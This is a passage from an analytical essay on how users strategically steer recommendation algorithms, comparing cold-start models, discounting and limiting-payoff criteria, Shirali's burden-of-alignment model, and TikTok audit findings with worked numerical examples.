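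Haupt and colleagues use the third comparison to show how much strategic behaviour can waste. A hits station would please everybody, and nobody would need to steer its recommendations. But a naive platform's data show no advantage in it, because jazz fans have hidden that they like hits. In the original example, everyone likes mainstream items, though slightly less reliably than rock fans like rock, and recommending them to everyone is still close to the best possible outcome.

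They also call it unfair that minority users miss out on mainstream items they like. In this example, though, jazz fans do much better by avoiding hits than when everyone behaves naively. This hurts rock fans, since about half of them leave an empty record and get a jazz station.

Naive behaviour is bad for jazz fans because the platform has little evidence about each listener. When it can't tell which group a listener belongs to, it recommends what the larger group likes. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, proves that this happens even when the platform only wants to please its users and nobody acts strategically. If the noise affects both groups symmetrically, the minority's favourite content never gets a larger share of recommendations than the minority's share of users. In the example, 13% of listeners get the jazz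 station when everyone plays what they like.

Haupt shows that when noise is asymmetric, the minority's content can get up to twice the minority's share. Avoiding hits creates this asymmetry because a jazz fan's record can no longer look like a rock fan's, while a rock fan's record can still look like a jazz fan's by chance. As a result, 73% of listeners get the jazz station. In *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, Haupt (2025) likewise suggests that users' efforts to be understood correctly may cause asymmetric errors.

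Strategic behaviour can therefore make a platform more accurate and still leave users worse off on average. When jazz fans avoid hits, 72% of listeners get the right station, compared with 68% when everyone behaves naively. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, define incentives as aligned if some prediction rule makes no more errors on strategically altered data than the best rule makes on unaltered data. The jazz example meets this definition, but the definition counts only errors. It leaves out the hits that jazz fans miss, and that loss outweighs the gain in accuracy.

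#### Effects on others in the same group

Haupt and colleagues also state a theorem that if there are two types of user and one exaggerates, each member of that group would be at least as well off if the other members stopped. They attribute this to the platform overestimating how strong the group's tastes are. If most jazz fans play every jazz song, for example, a listening history with little jazz looks less like a jazz fan's.

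This explanation works for playing too much jazz but not for avoiding hits, although the theorem is meant to cover both. In the example with two stations, jazz fans who avoid hits help each other. If the other fans went back to playing hits, the service would start giving the rock station to people with empty records. A fan who still avoided hits would then get the jazz station 28% of the time instead of always.

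Majority users can also help the minority. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* also models a platform that learns first and recommends afterwards. The platform keeps only the strongest patterns in everyone's ratings, so a small group's tastes can disappear entirely. If enough majority users rate a niche item highly, the platform keeps the minority's pattern and gives the minority better recommendations. But if they rate the item too highly, the platform will wrongly treat them as members of the minority.

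### Three remedies

#### Relying on what the platform already knows about tastes

A platform that anticipates steering serves its users at least as well as a naive one. Haupt and colleagues prove this by noting that the platform could always commit to the naive platform's policy, and users would respond as before, so it would choose a different policy only if it could do better. In the example, this platform would offer everyone hits.

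To do this, the platform needs to know the true distribution of tastes, but most of its data come from users who may be steering their recommendations. Haupt and colleagues suggest learning from explicit feedback, such as follows and "see less" buttons, because giving it doesn't reduce users' enjoyment. But users can steer with this feedback too. One TikTok user in their survey reported pressing "like" on animal videos to get away from darker content.

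A cruder version requires less knowledge. The platform treats the minority as larger than it appears in the data. Unclear records then count in the minority's favour, so its members have less need to exaggerate. Haupt and colleagues argue that, with two types of user, this can leave the minority at least as well off in either stage, though not necessarily in both at once.

This may leave other users much worse off. In the example with 10% jazz fans, the service would have to act as if they were about 55% of listeners before it gave a jazz station to listeners whose tastes were unclear. Jazz fans would then stop playing songs they dislike, and their total would rise from 0.99 to 2.20. Rock fans' total would fall from 2.67 to 1.23, because 72% of them would get a jazz station.

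#### An automatic incognito mode

The platform can also promise users that it will ignore certain items when it chooses recommendations. If it ignores hits, a jazz fan can play them without affecting what is recommended later. This suits items that most people like about equally, since these would reveal little about anyone's tastes if people consumed them without trying to influence their recommendations. The platform must commit credibly, because users who doubt the promise will keep avoiding hits.

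When the service ignores hits, it also loses the information that jazz fans had provided by holding back from them. In the example with 45% jazz fans, the service again treats listeners with unclear records as rock fans. The average rises from 1.95 to 2.02, but jazz fans drop from 2.33 to 1.23, because the hits they can now enjoy are worth much less to them than the stations they lose. Haupt and colleagues note the same trade-off in their example, where the minority gets better cold starts but worse recommendations later.

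Spotify lets users do something similar for themselves. According to Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or a track from your taste profile*, they can exclude the music they sleep to, for example. But the page says only that excluded listening will have "less impact" on recommendations, so a cautious user may still have some reason to hold back.

#### A different cold start

The third option is to change what the platform shows new users. Haupt and colleagues look for cold-start items that users enjoy but that different groups disagree on, so that their responses tell the groups apart. Replacing an item with one that is better in both respects helps, but the two qualities often conflict. Everybody enjoys hits, for example, so enjoying one reveals little about which group a listener belongs to.

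Suppose the service drops hits from the cold start and offers rock and jazz half the time each. A jazz fan's chance of getting the right station rises to 39%, from 28% when the cold start includes hits but the service ignores them. But every listener loses 0.17 of enjoyment in the cold start, so on average the change is worthwhile only if w is above 3.4. The longer the second stage, the more a platform should favour informative items over popular ones.

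The platform could also ask users what they like. TikTok (2023) describes a feed that starts from interests users express when they join and then adjusts to what they do. In the jazz example, truthful answers would get every listener the right station without any loss, and nobody would have a reason to lie because the service's objective matches its users'.

### What the two stages leave out

In this model, users steer only during the cold start, because nothing they do later can change their recommendations. The model therefore can't show a user's restraint fading as the end approaches, as it did in the cat video example. It can't show changes within the cold start either, because Haupt and colleagues assume that users don't remember earlier items, so each follows one plan throughout. A jazz fan who did remember could play one jazz song to be sure of the jazz station, then enjoy hits for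 the rest of the cold start.

The weight w also combines three factors that a longer model would separate: how long a user expects to stay, how much she discounts later songs, and how far ahead she plans. A weight of 2 could mean two more songs that matter as much as the present one, or an endless series with a discount factor of 2/3. A user who plans only two songs ahead would behave the same way even if she expected to stay for years. Raising w makes steering more attractive in all these cases, but a platform can't infer from this whether users would respond to a longer subscription.

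The biggest simplification is that the platform stops learning. A jazz fan who gets the rock station keeps it for good, which makes the cold start unusually important. On a real service, she could skip the rock songs until the recommendations changed. If the platform corrected its mistake after one song, the mistake would affect only that song, and with a weight of 1 she would have no reason to avoid hits.

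Continued learning could also make steering more burdensome, because she would have to keep avoiding hits if playing them later could still lose her the jazz station. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that learning and recommending overlap in practice. They separate the two to bring out forces that they expect to operate with or without that overlap. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* reduces its many rounds to one because repeated play among many users is difficult to analyse.

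## What counts as looking ahead when there is no last interaction?

Someone who uses a music service rarely knows which song will be her last there, so she has no final interaction to work backwards from. She can't compare plain totals either, because the payoffs from an endless series of songs add up to an infinite amount whether she steers or not. Some models get round this by discounting later payoffs, which keeps the total finite. Others disregard the early payoffs and compare what the user receives per interaction once her feed has settled. The two approaches can disagree about whether the same user should decline the same song. (The song and film figures below are new calculations, not published results.)

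### Discounting

Suppose the user multiplies each payoff by γ for every song that separates it from the present. If she always listens to the singer, she gets

rₐ + γrₐ + γ²rₐ + … = rₐ / (1 − γ).

If she declines the first k songs, she gets nothing until the feed changes and r_b from then on:

γᵏr_b + γᵏ⁺¹r_b + … = γᵏr_b / (1 − γ).

Both totals have the same divisor, so steering pays when

γᵏ > rₐ / r_b.

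The singer is worth 0.8 and calm music 1, so γᵏ has to exceed 0.8. The next table expresses this condition in effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ), and compares them with the number of songs she would need if she knew when the session would end.

| Refusals needed (k) | γ must exceed | Effective horizon | Songs left, with a known ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.928 | 13.95 | 15 |
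| 10 | 0.978 | 45.3 | 50 |

In either case, steering pays if the refusals make up less than a fifth of the total weight she gives to present and future songs. With a known ending, every song has the same weight, so three refusals make up exactly a fifth of 15 songs, and steering pays only if there are more than 15. With discounting, the second and third refusals weigh a little less than the first because they come later, so steering can pay with an effective horizon slightly shorter than 15 songs.

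When k = 1, giving up 0.8 now to gain 0.2 on every later song is a return of 25% per song. A user with discount factor γ requires a return of at least (1 − γ)/γ, which is 25% when γ is 0.8. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, use the same comparison for someone deciding whether to try an unfamiliar option. She gives up something now to try it, and what she learns benefits her at every later step.

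### When the relationship could end at any time

If γ is the probability that another song follows, a user with γ = 0.9 expects to hear ten songs, including the current one. If she is still listening after 50 songs, she again expects ten. Her incentive to steer the recommendations therefore doesn't decline over time, because the expected number of remaining songs stays the same.

For the user who holds back from cat videos, a click gives 1 and lowers every later payoff by 0.1. When she doesn't know which video will be her last, she always expects γ/(1 − γ) more, so she holds back if the effective horizon is more than 11. The threshold is the same with a known ending. But a user who knows she will see 20 videos starts clicking when ten remain, whereas a user who will see 20 on average never clicks, even on the video that turns out to be the last, when a click would have done no harm.

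When a user is both impatient and at risk of leaving, the two factors multiply. Suppose steering the platform takes three refusals. A user who discounts by a factor of 0.95 per song but is certain to stay would steer, since 0.95³ is 0.86. A patient user who stays with probability 0.95 after each song would steer for the same reason. A user with both traits has a combined γ of about 0.90, and 0.90³ is 0.73, so she listens to the singer.

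Using a constant γ also means assuming that nothing she does affects how long she stays. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, warn that discounting may misrepresent a random ending when the chance of ending depends on the situation or on the decision-maker's actions. For example, declining songs is tedious and might make her more likely to close the app. If her chance of staying after each declined song is 0.92 rather than 0.95, her chance of getting through three refusals drops from 86% to 78%, which is below the 80% needed to make steering worthwhile.

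#### When the user doesn't know how likely she is to stay

A new user may not know her chance of staying after each song. Suppose that at first she considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each further song is evidence that she is likely to stay. At the first song, the chance of another is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 at the second song, 3/4 at the third and 4/5 at the fourth. At the tenth song, she has an even chance of hearing at least ten more.

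This affects when she steers. With k = 1, she can decline the present song or wait and decline the next one. If she declines now, she loses 0.8, but the next song, if there is one, will be calm and she won't have to decline it. After that, the two plans are identical, so declining now is better only if the chance of a next song is above 0.8. She listens to the first three songs, is indifferent at the fourth and, if she hasn't declined yet, declines the fifth.

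When the ending is known, a user has the most reason to steer at the start, but this user has more reason to steer the longer she stays. This assumes the platform still needs only one refusal after she has listened to several of the singer's songs. If it needed more, waiting would be less attractive.

Her belief is a special case of a result from a 1998 paper by Sozou, which Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) use in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. The result concerns an agent that may not survive to collect a later reward. If the risk per step is constant and known, the agent should discount by the same factor at every step. If the agent is unsure how large the risk is, its chance of surviving t steps can take the form 1/(1 + κt), where κ is the average risk it expects. This chance falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The listener's belief corresponds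 to κ = 1. Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general formula in which the discount rate falls less steeply the more certain the agent is about the risk, until the rate is constant.

Psychologists call discounting of this shape hyperbolic, and many experiments have found it in people and animals. It could reflect uncertainty about the future, or it could be how impatience works, and the two would lead to different behaviour. The uncertain user learns from each song that another is likely to follow. An impatient user with the same discount function always gives the next song half the weight of the present one. At each song, her best plan is to decline the third or fourth song after it. When that song arrives, she makes the same plan again, so she never declines.

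### The limiting payoff

The 2023 model by Cen and colleagues uses the limiting payoff, so only the feed the user ends up with matters, not how long she takes to get it.

The platform starts with a fixed list of user models, each of which gives the probability of every response to every item. It weights each model by how likely the model seems. After each response, the platform updates the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to that response, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

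The film platform from earlier has three models: a horror fan, a comedy fan and someone who clicks on anything. Suppose each model predicts a click on 60% of the films of the right kind and on none of the others. All three start with a weight of one third.

The user ignores a comedy. This was certain under the horror-fan model and had a probability of 40% under the other two, so the weight on the horror fan rises to 56% and the others fall to 22% each. She then clicks on a horror film, which had a probability of zero under the comedy-fan model, so that model's weight drops to zero permanently. The horror fan now has 71% and the person who clicks on anything has 29%. Each further comedy she ignores multiplies the odds in favour of the horror fan by 2.5. After she has ignored five comedies in total, the probability that she is a horror fan is 99%.

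A single click on a comedy would rule out the horror-fan model in the same way, and ignoring comedies afterward could not restore it. A user who wants the horror feed therefore has to ignore every comedy from the start.

#### Payoffs after beliefs settle

Cen and colleagues describe where this process ends using a globally stable set, a group of user models that ends up with all the weight, with probability 1, whatever nonzero weights the platform started with. If the user ignores all comedies and clicks on the horror films she likes, the horror-fan model alone forms such a set. If she clicks on everything she likes, the model of someone who clicks on anything forms one instead.

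The strategic user ignores comedies because, as before, she enjoys 60% of the horror feed, compared with 55% of the mixed feed she would get by clicking on everything she likes. If she ignored horror films instead, she would get a comedy feed and enjoy only 50% of it.

The platform also makes some recommendations at random. A user who ignores comedies enjoys only 30% of the random recommendations, because she has to pass over the comedies she likes. Ignoring comedies stops being worthwhile if more than one recommendation in six is random. Cen and colleagues' formula also includes a loss from departing from naive behaviour. This loss would be small in a settled horror feed, because she would rarely see a comedy.

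In other cases, the user may only be able to narrow the outcome down to several models. Cen and colleagues then assume that she cautiously picks the policy with the highest worst-case payoff across all beliefs about those models. Suppose she knew only that the platform would settle on either the horror fan or the person who clicks on anything. If she ignored comedies and got the mixed feed, she would enjoy only 30% of it. If she clicked on everything she liked, she would enjoy at least 55% of either feed. She would therefore behave naively, even though ignoring comedies might have led to a better feed.

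Cen and colleagues give two reasons for using the limiting payoff. Discounted sums are often hard to calculate, and the researchers think users consider how platforms use their data without much regard for when the consequences arrive. The second reason is a claim about psychology that they assume in the model and don't test. With the limiting payoff, a platform can't remove users' incentive to steer by waiting before it uses new data.

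#### What it leaves out

Under the limiting payoff, a user should decline the singer whatever k is, because calm music is worth 1 per song and the singer 0.8. The comparison leaves out what the user loses by refusing. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, the study of how software agents learn from rewards, with a closely related criterion, the long-run average reward. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) calls it an important limitation that the average "ignores any reward obtained in finite time".

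The limiting payoff does not show how long a strategic user takes to catch up with a naive one. In the film example, suppose the platform starts with equal weight on the horror fan and the person who clicks on anything, and makes no random recommendations. A user who ignores comedies does worse than a naive user at first, because she passes over comedies she would have enjoyed. She catches up after roughly 50 recommendations. If the models predicted clicks on only 10% of films instead of 60%, an ignored comedy would be much weaker evidence, and she would need roughly 400 recommendations to catch up. The limiting payoff is the same in both cases because the settled feeds are the same.

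The limiting payoff is also the same for users who reach the same feed at different speeds. A user who declines the singer every time gets rid of her after three songs. Another, who declines her at random once in every hundred songs, takes about 300 songs. Both end up with calm music, so each has a limiting payoff of 1.

A stricter criterion, Blackwell optimality, removes such ties. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor above some value less than 1 (Dewanto and Gallagher). With k = 3, that value is 0.928, and the best policy above it is to decline straight away, so declining once in a hundred songs is not Blackwell optimal. But the criterion still assumes as much patience as the problem requires. Steering is Blackwell optimal even if the platform needs a thousand refusals, because some discount factor close enough to 1 will justify it.

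### The three criteria on the same cases

The next table applies each criterion to three users. The first knows she will have 20 interactions. The second discounts with γ = 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20. The third considers only the limiting payoff.

| Case | 20 interactions, known ending | γ = 0.95, no last interaction | Limiting payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three refusals remove the singer | Decline (17 against 16) | Decline (17.1 against 16) | Decline (1 against 0.8 per song) |
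| A thousand refusals remove the singer | Listen | Listen | Decline |
| A click on a cat video gains 1 and lowers every later payoff by 0.1 | Skip the first nine, click on the last ten | Never click | Never click |

All three users agree when the sacrifice is brief and the gain lasts. They disagree when the gain arrives late. The first user would need more than 5,000 songs to justify a thousand refusals, and the second would need an effective horizon of about 4,480. The third would make the sacrifice regardless.

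In the cat video case, the discounting user and the user with a limiting payoff behave alike because neither has a last interaction to prepare for, but they would respond differently to a larger gain. If a click gained 2 instead of 1, the discounting user would click every time, because the later harm adds up to only 1.9. The user with a limiting payoff would not click even for a gain of 1,000, because a single gain adds nothing to an average over endless interactions, while the harm continues forever.

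The discounted sum is therefore the more plausible criterion for a person choosing what to watch tonight. The limiting payoff is more useful for finding out which feeds a platform's algorithm makes possible, and which habits lead to them, when the learning period is short compared with the time she will use the platform.

### When a long horizon resembles an endless one

In a long enough session, the losses that the limiting payoff leaves out have little effect on the average payoff. A user who needs three refusals gets T − 3 calm songs out of T. Her average payoff is 0.85 with 20 songs, 0.97 with 100 and 0.997 with 1,000, approaching the limiting payoff of 1.

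Her behaviour doesn't have to converge as sessions get longer, even though her average payoff does. A user who knows when the session ends will click on the last ten cat videos, however long the session is. Compared with never clicking, this gains her 5.5 in total, so the gain per video falls from 0.275 in a session of 20 to 0.0055 in a session of 1,000. Dewanto and Gallagher give a similar example from basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the best choice only in the final seconds, however long the game has lasted.

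However, the averages don't always converge to the same value. Renault (2008), in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*, distinguishes between long horizons of known and unknown length. A decision-maker who knows the exact length can tailor her plan to it, while one who doesn't needs a single plan that does well for every sufficiently long horizon.

An artificial example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a platform lets the user decline as many songs as she likes at the start, then plays one calm song for each refusal, followed only by songs that are worth nothing to her. If she knows there will be T songs, she can decline the first half, enjoy the second half and get an average of 0.5. If she doesn't know T, the calm songs will eventually run out however many songs she chooses to decline, and her long-run average is 0. A very patient discounting user gets a weighted average of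 about 0.25, because her best plan is to stop declining when the remaining songs carry half the total weight.

Renault proves that this conflict can't arise when the number of possible situations is finite. For any margin the user chooses, a single plan then comes within that margin of the best possible average for every long enough horizon. If the platform in the example counted at most 50 refusals, all three averages would approach 0. The singer example also has finitely many situations, because the platform only needs to track how many refusals remain.

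In 1992, Lehrer and Sorin established a condition under which discounted and finite averages agree more generally. *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (2010) restates their result, which is that the best finite averages converge uniformly as the horizon grows if and only if the best discounted averages converge uniformly as γ approaches 1, and the two limits are then equal. "Uniformly" means that one horizon is long enough for every starting point. The artificial example fails this condition because a user who has already saved up a million refusals needs a far longer horizon before her average settles than one who has saved up ten, and no single horizon is long enough for everyone.

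### What the last round costs

A problem from economics gives a more exact measure of how much a known ending matters. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, study a planner who repeatedly gives a single resource to one of several people. For example, the planner might distribute deliveries among food banks. In each round, each person privately learns how much the resource is worth to them and reports a value, which may be false. The planner wants to give the resource to whoever values it most but can't charge for it.

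If there is only one round, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. With many rounds, the planner can discourage exaggeration by giving less later to people who report high values now. This can't work in the last round, so the reports are again almost worthless and the planner may give the resource to the wrong person. If the expected loss in that round is C, it adds C/T to the average loss per round over T rounds. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that no scheme can avoid a loss of this order, unless the planner could have made the best choice without any reports.

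How much this matters depends on how well the planner could do without a last round. The next table shows, for three kinds of values, how the average loss changes as people become more patient or the number of rounds grows.

| What people's values are like | Loss with discounting | Loss with T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A few fixed levels, and someone never ties for the highest value | In proportion to √(1 − γ) | In proportion to 1/√T |
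| Spread smoothly over a range | In proportion to 1 − γ | Close to 1/T |
| Everyone who could win sometimes ties with someone else for the highest value | Exponentially small | Close to 1/T |

("Close to 1/T" allows for an extra factor that grows no faster than the logarithm of T.) In the first row, the planner loses so much in the earlier rounds that the last one makes little difference. In the third, the planner can use ties, where either choice is equally good for the group, to reward one person or penalise another. The loss almost vanishes when there is no known ending, but with T rounds the last round alone keeps it at 1/T or more.

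Blanchard and Jaillet connect the two settings by replacing the discount factor with

γ(T) = 1 − 1/T.

With T rounds left, the current round accounts for 1/T of a person's average payoff and future rounds for 1 − 1/T. In a discounted average with no last round, the present accounts for 1 − γ and the future for γ, so the two match when γ(T) = 1 − 1/T. Whatever a planner can achieve in T rounds is provably also achievable without a last round when people discount by γ(T). The converse fails because people have no future payoff to consider in the last of the T rounds.

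The same formula applies to the listener, although she faces a fixed algorithm and doesn't compete with anyone. With ten songs left, she weighs the future as if γ were 0.9. With five left, γ(5) is 0.8, the value at which a single refusal breaks even. At the last song, γ is 0, so she behaves naively.

The formula also explains why three refusals require 15 songs when the ending is known but an effective horizon of only 13.95 when it is not. A discounting user multiplies by the same γ at each refusal. With a known ending, the factor falls with each refusal, from 14/15 to 13/14 to 12/13. Their product is 12/15, or 0.8, so a user with 15 songs left only just breaks even.

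## How far ahead must a user look before steering a feed pays?

If one refusal is enough to replace the singer, worth 0.8, with calm music, worth 1, steering pays once the user's effective horizon exceeds five interactions. Shirali reaches the same figure from a fuller model, in which the platform wants as much of the user's time as it can get and other people's habits affect what it recommends to her. Shirali calls the required horizon the burden of alignment, because a user has to plan at least that far ahead before it is worth bringing the recommendations into line with her interests. (The listener shares, the table of signal thresholds and the break-even figures for TikTok and Instagram below are new calculations.)

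### Choosing whether to listen, but not for how long

Shirali splits each response between the user's deliberate side, which decides whether to start listening, and her impulsive side, which decides how long to continue. After the user accepts a first song, the service automatically plays others until she stops listening, so one interaction can last much longer than a single song. Five interactions, each begun by a separate decision to listen, might fill a working day.

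She can choose whether to start the singer's songs, but once they start she keeps listening, so she can only influence the platform by refusing to start them. If she also controlled how long she listened, she would have an easier way to steer. She could play calm music for an hour and the singer for a minute, and a platform that maximises listening time would soon recommend more calm music.

The model has two kinds of item, here calm music and a more tempting singer. Everyone listens longer to the singer, but working listeners get more out of calm music while fans get more out of the singer, so the platform's interests match the fans'. The same person can be a working listener in the morning and a fan at night. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A company that charges for each call earns more from long conversations, which may suit a student but not an engineer who wants a quick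 answer.

Suppose the singer keeps people listening for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. If a listener who is working always accepts the singer, the platform has no reason to switch to calm music. Calm music earns the platform more only if the listener accepts the singer less than half the time.

In this model the users commit first, whereas in the cold-start model the platform committed first to a rule. Each type of user commits to a probability of accepting each item, and the algorithm then chooses the recommendations that maximize listening time, given those probabilities and each type's share of users. In equilibrium, no type can do better by changing its own probabilities while the others keep theirs.

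### Why the platform starts with the singer

When a session begins, the platform doesn't know whether it is dealing with a working listener or a fan. Shirali proves that the best algorithm gives each type a score,

h = (1 − γₚ)(fₐLₐ − f_bL_b) / [(1 − γₚfₐ)(1 − γₚf_b)].

Here fₐ and f_b are the probabilities that this type accepts the tempting item and the other item, Lₐ and L_b are the average listening times, and γₚ is the platform's own discount factor. The algorithm averages the scores, weighting each by that type's current probability, and recommends the tempting item if the result is zero or more.

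Suppose working listeners always refuse the singer, fans accept whatever comes on, and γₚ is 0.9. With time in units of ten minutes, working listeners score −1 and fans score 10. The platform therefore starts with the singer unless working listeners make up more than 91% of users.

The platform does this because wrongly offering calm music loses much more listening time than wrongly offering the singer. A working listener who is offered the singer refuses, and the platform loses ten minutes of listening before it corrects itself. But a fan who is offered calm music accepts it, so the platform learns nothing and loses ten minutes at every interaction from then on.

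A working listener in a smaller group will therefore get the singer first. Fans never refuse the singer, so one refusal identifies her with certainty, and she gets calm music from then on. Refusing pays when γ is greater than rₐ/r_b, which is the same as

1/(1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − rₐ).

With values of 0.8 and 1, the right-hand side is 5, the same as in the formula for a known ending with k = 1. Above this threshold, she refuses the singer every time it is recommended, and below it she always accepts. Shirali describes the second case as the algorithm having aligned her with its own objective.

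### Groups large enough to set the default

If working listeners make up a large enough share of users, the threshold no longer matters to them. Shirali defines a group's steerable set as the acceptance probabilities for the tempting item that would lead the platform to start with the better item. Let λ be the group's share of users and m the sum of the other groups' scores, each multiplied by that group's share. A probability x belongs to the steerable set if it is below L_b/Lₐ and

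λL_b − m − x(λLₐ − γₚm) ≥ 0.

The set is non-empty if and only if λL_b ≥ m. In that case it runs from zero to some maximum, so refusing more often never weakens the group's position.

With 95% working listeners and 5% fans, m is 0.5 and the steerable set runs from 0 to 0.31, so the platform starts with calm music even if working listeners would accept the singer up to 31% of the time. Because they always accept calm music, the platform never recommends the singer to them. They get what they want from the first interaction without refusing anything, however short their horizon.

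This result depends on each type of listener acting as a single player. A real listener can't change the default alone, so a large group of short-sighted listeners might each accept the singer whenever she came on and, as a group, lose the default.

In this example, working listeners do worse when the platform is more patient. If it considered only the next interaction, they would need to make up just over half of users to get calm music by default, rather than 91%, and at a 95% share they could accept the singer up to 47% of the time. Shirali points out that, for a given positive m, a more patient platform responds to milder refusals. But here patience also raises m enough to outweigh that benefit, because a patient platform gives more weight to the time it would lose by playing calm music to fans.

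### What short-sighted users lose

Shirali measures the loss from short-sightedness as regret, which is how much less a user gets in total over T interactions than an almost perfectly patient user would. Neither total is discounted.

When the platform starts with the singer, a patient working listener refuses once and gets T − 1 over T interactions. A user below the threshold gets 0.8T, so she is 19 behind after 100 interactions and 199 behind after 1,000, and the gap keeps growing. A user above the threshold makes the same choices as the patient one. Her regret stays constant because she gives up only one interaction to identify herself, however long she uses the service.

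Whether the growing gap is a real loss depends on why she discounts. If she is impatient, she may well look back after 100 interactions and wish she had refused. But suppose γ is 0.75 because she has a one-in-four chance of leaving after each interaction. She can then expect four interactions, worth 3.2 in total if she accepts the singer and 3 if she refuses, so accepting is the right choice. The gap after 100 interactions is not a good measure of her loss, because she will probably leave before then.

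### What an extra click is worth

A user who refuses an item to identify herself loses everything the item would have given her. Shirali therefore adds a signal that takes only a little effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing for the user directly but lets the platform observe the click.

With this option, a foresighted working listener clicks when the singer comes up and accepts the singer just under half the time. If the click costs 0.05, she can expect 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 from that interaction instead of nothing. Compared with accepting the singer outright, she gives up 0.45 rather than 0.8, and each later interaction with calm music still gains her 0.2. The threshold falls from 5 to 3.25. In general, with a signal cost of s, it is

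[r_b − (rₐ · L_b/Lₐ − s)] / (r_b − rₐ).

She still has to refuse the singer more often than not because the platform wants her time. If she clicked but always accepted the singer, the platform would know that she preferred calm music and would play the singer anyway. The signal therefore helps least with the most absorbing items, as the next table shows for a click that lowers her utility by 0.05.

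| How much longer the tempting item holds her | Highest acceptance rate that still discourages the platform | Effective horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as long | Just under 80% | 2.05 |
| 2 times | Just under 50% | 3.25 |
| 4 times | Just under 25% | 4.25 |
| 10 times | Just under 10% | 4.85 |

If the singer held her attention more than 16 times as long, she would lose more by clicking than she saved, so she would do better to refuse outright.

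TikTok's "Not interested" button seems to work better than this. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, the accounts that used the button watched every cooking video before pressing it, yet cooking fell to 4.75% of their feed. A platform that optimized only for watch time, and predicted that these accounts would keep watching, would have kept recommending cooking. TikTok apparently counts the button separately from watch time, so users don't need to look as far ahead as in Shirali's model for steering to be worthwhile.

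### Why one refusal is rarely enough

The threshold of five depends on the algorithm knowing how each type of user behaves. Shirali defends this assumption by citing the amount of behavioural data platforms collect. But even a platform with perfect statistics can't identify a user from one refusal if other people sometimes refuse the same item.

Suppose only 1% of users are working listeners, and fans refuse any item one time in five because the phone rings or they have heard the song too often. Each refusal of the singer then multiplies the odds that the user is a working listener by five. A platform that plays whatever it predicts she will listen to longer next time would switch to calm music after three refusals, so a working listener would need an effective horizon of about 14 for steering to benefit her. If fans refused half the time, the platform would switch after six refusals, and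 she would need a horizon of about 27.

Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that their aims stay fixed during a session and that the algorithm learns only from which items they accept, not from how long they listen. The last assumption limits the harm from impulsive choices. If the platform also learned from listening time, each impulsive choice would worsen a user's later recommendations in proportion to how absorbing the item was.

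Watch time appears to matter on TikTok, though older audits disagree about how much. *AutoLike* (2025) cites one that found TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of videos, influenced most by likes and follows. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found their results hard to reproduce and soon out of date. In its own tests, watching videos changed the feed more consistently than liking them.

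### How quickly TikTok responds

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how quickly TikTok detects a user's interest in a topic. Their accounts searched for a topic, watched the first 25 results, and then watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in their feed. Other accounts skipped every video, which shows how much of the topic TikTok recommends to someone who has shown no interest in it.

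The last column of the table shows the level the topic's share must fall to before skipping every video on the topic is better than watching them all. The calculation is for a user who values videos on the topic at 0.8, other videos at 1 and skipped videos at 0.

| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share for accounts that skipped everything | Share below which skipping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
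| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 8.9% |

A user who skips cooking videos until her feed looks like that of someone with no interest in them would barely gain. In the later comparison, she would end up worse off. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, and its share would have to fall below 6.1% for her to benefit, which it would not. The usual threshold assumes that the item disappears after k refusals. If TikTok keeps recommending some cooking to everyone, skipping it may not benefit her at any horizon. She also couldn't safely watch the few cooking videos that remain, since cooking recommendations rose again for all five accounts that went back to watching them after a period of skipping. TikTok rarely recommends fitness or sports betting to users who have shown no interest in them, so a user with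 a long enough horizon can gain by skipping those videos.

Using the "Not interested" button takes far fewer refusals than skipping. In the cooking test, an account pressed it on 4.75% of 200 videos, or about ten times, and its feed was no longer significantly different from one without personalisation. Ten is therefore a rough upper limit on the presses needed for cooking in that test. But across 15 runs on the three topics, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in only ten, with no significant difference in the other five.

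#### Evidence from people's own feeds

Automated accounts behave more consistently than people. The Washington Post instead analysed the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025). The Post compared how many of the 50 videos before and the 50 after each video were on its topic, separating cases where the user skipped the video from those where they watched at least 90% of it.

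On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics in full, and 2.2 skips for mental health. If these effects simply add up, someone who has watched 20 such videos needs 26 skips to undo them for cats and 44 for mental health. To justify that many skips, she would need more than 130 remaining interactions for cats, or 220 for mental health. This assumes that a video is worth 0.8 to her now and 1 once the feed has changed, that a skipped video is worth nothing, and that she knows when she will stop. She would need fewer interactions if the feed improved along the way.

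These averages come from ordinary use, so they may partly reflect changes in people's interests. Someone who watches a video about ADHD to the end may also be searching for the subject that week, and those searches would bring more ADHD videos into her feed even if she had skipped that one. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendation system works.

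Some users find the button less effective than the audit suggests. One woman with obsessive compulsive disorder told the Post that pressing "not interested" no longer seemed to work. Kaplan and colleagues see no contradiction, because a feed can change by a statistically significant amount and still fall short of what a user expects. The accounts in their audit also rejected the topic every time, which few people would do.

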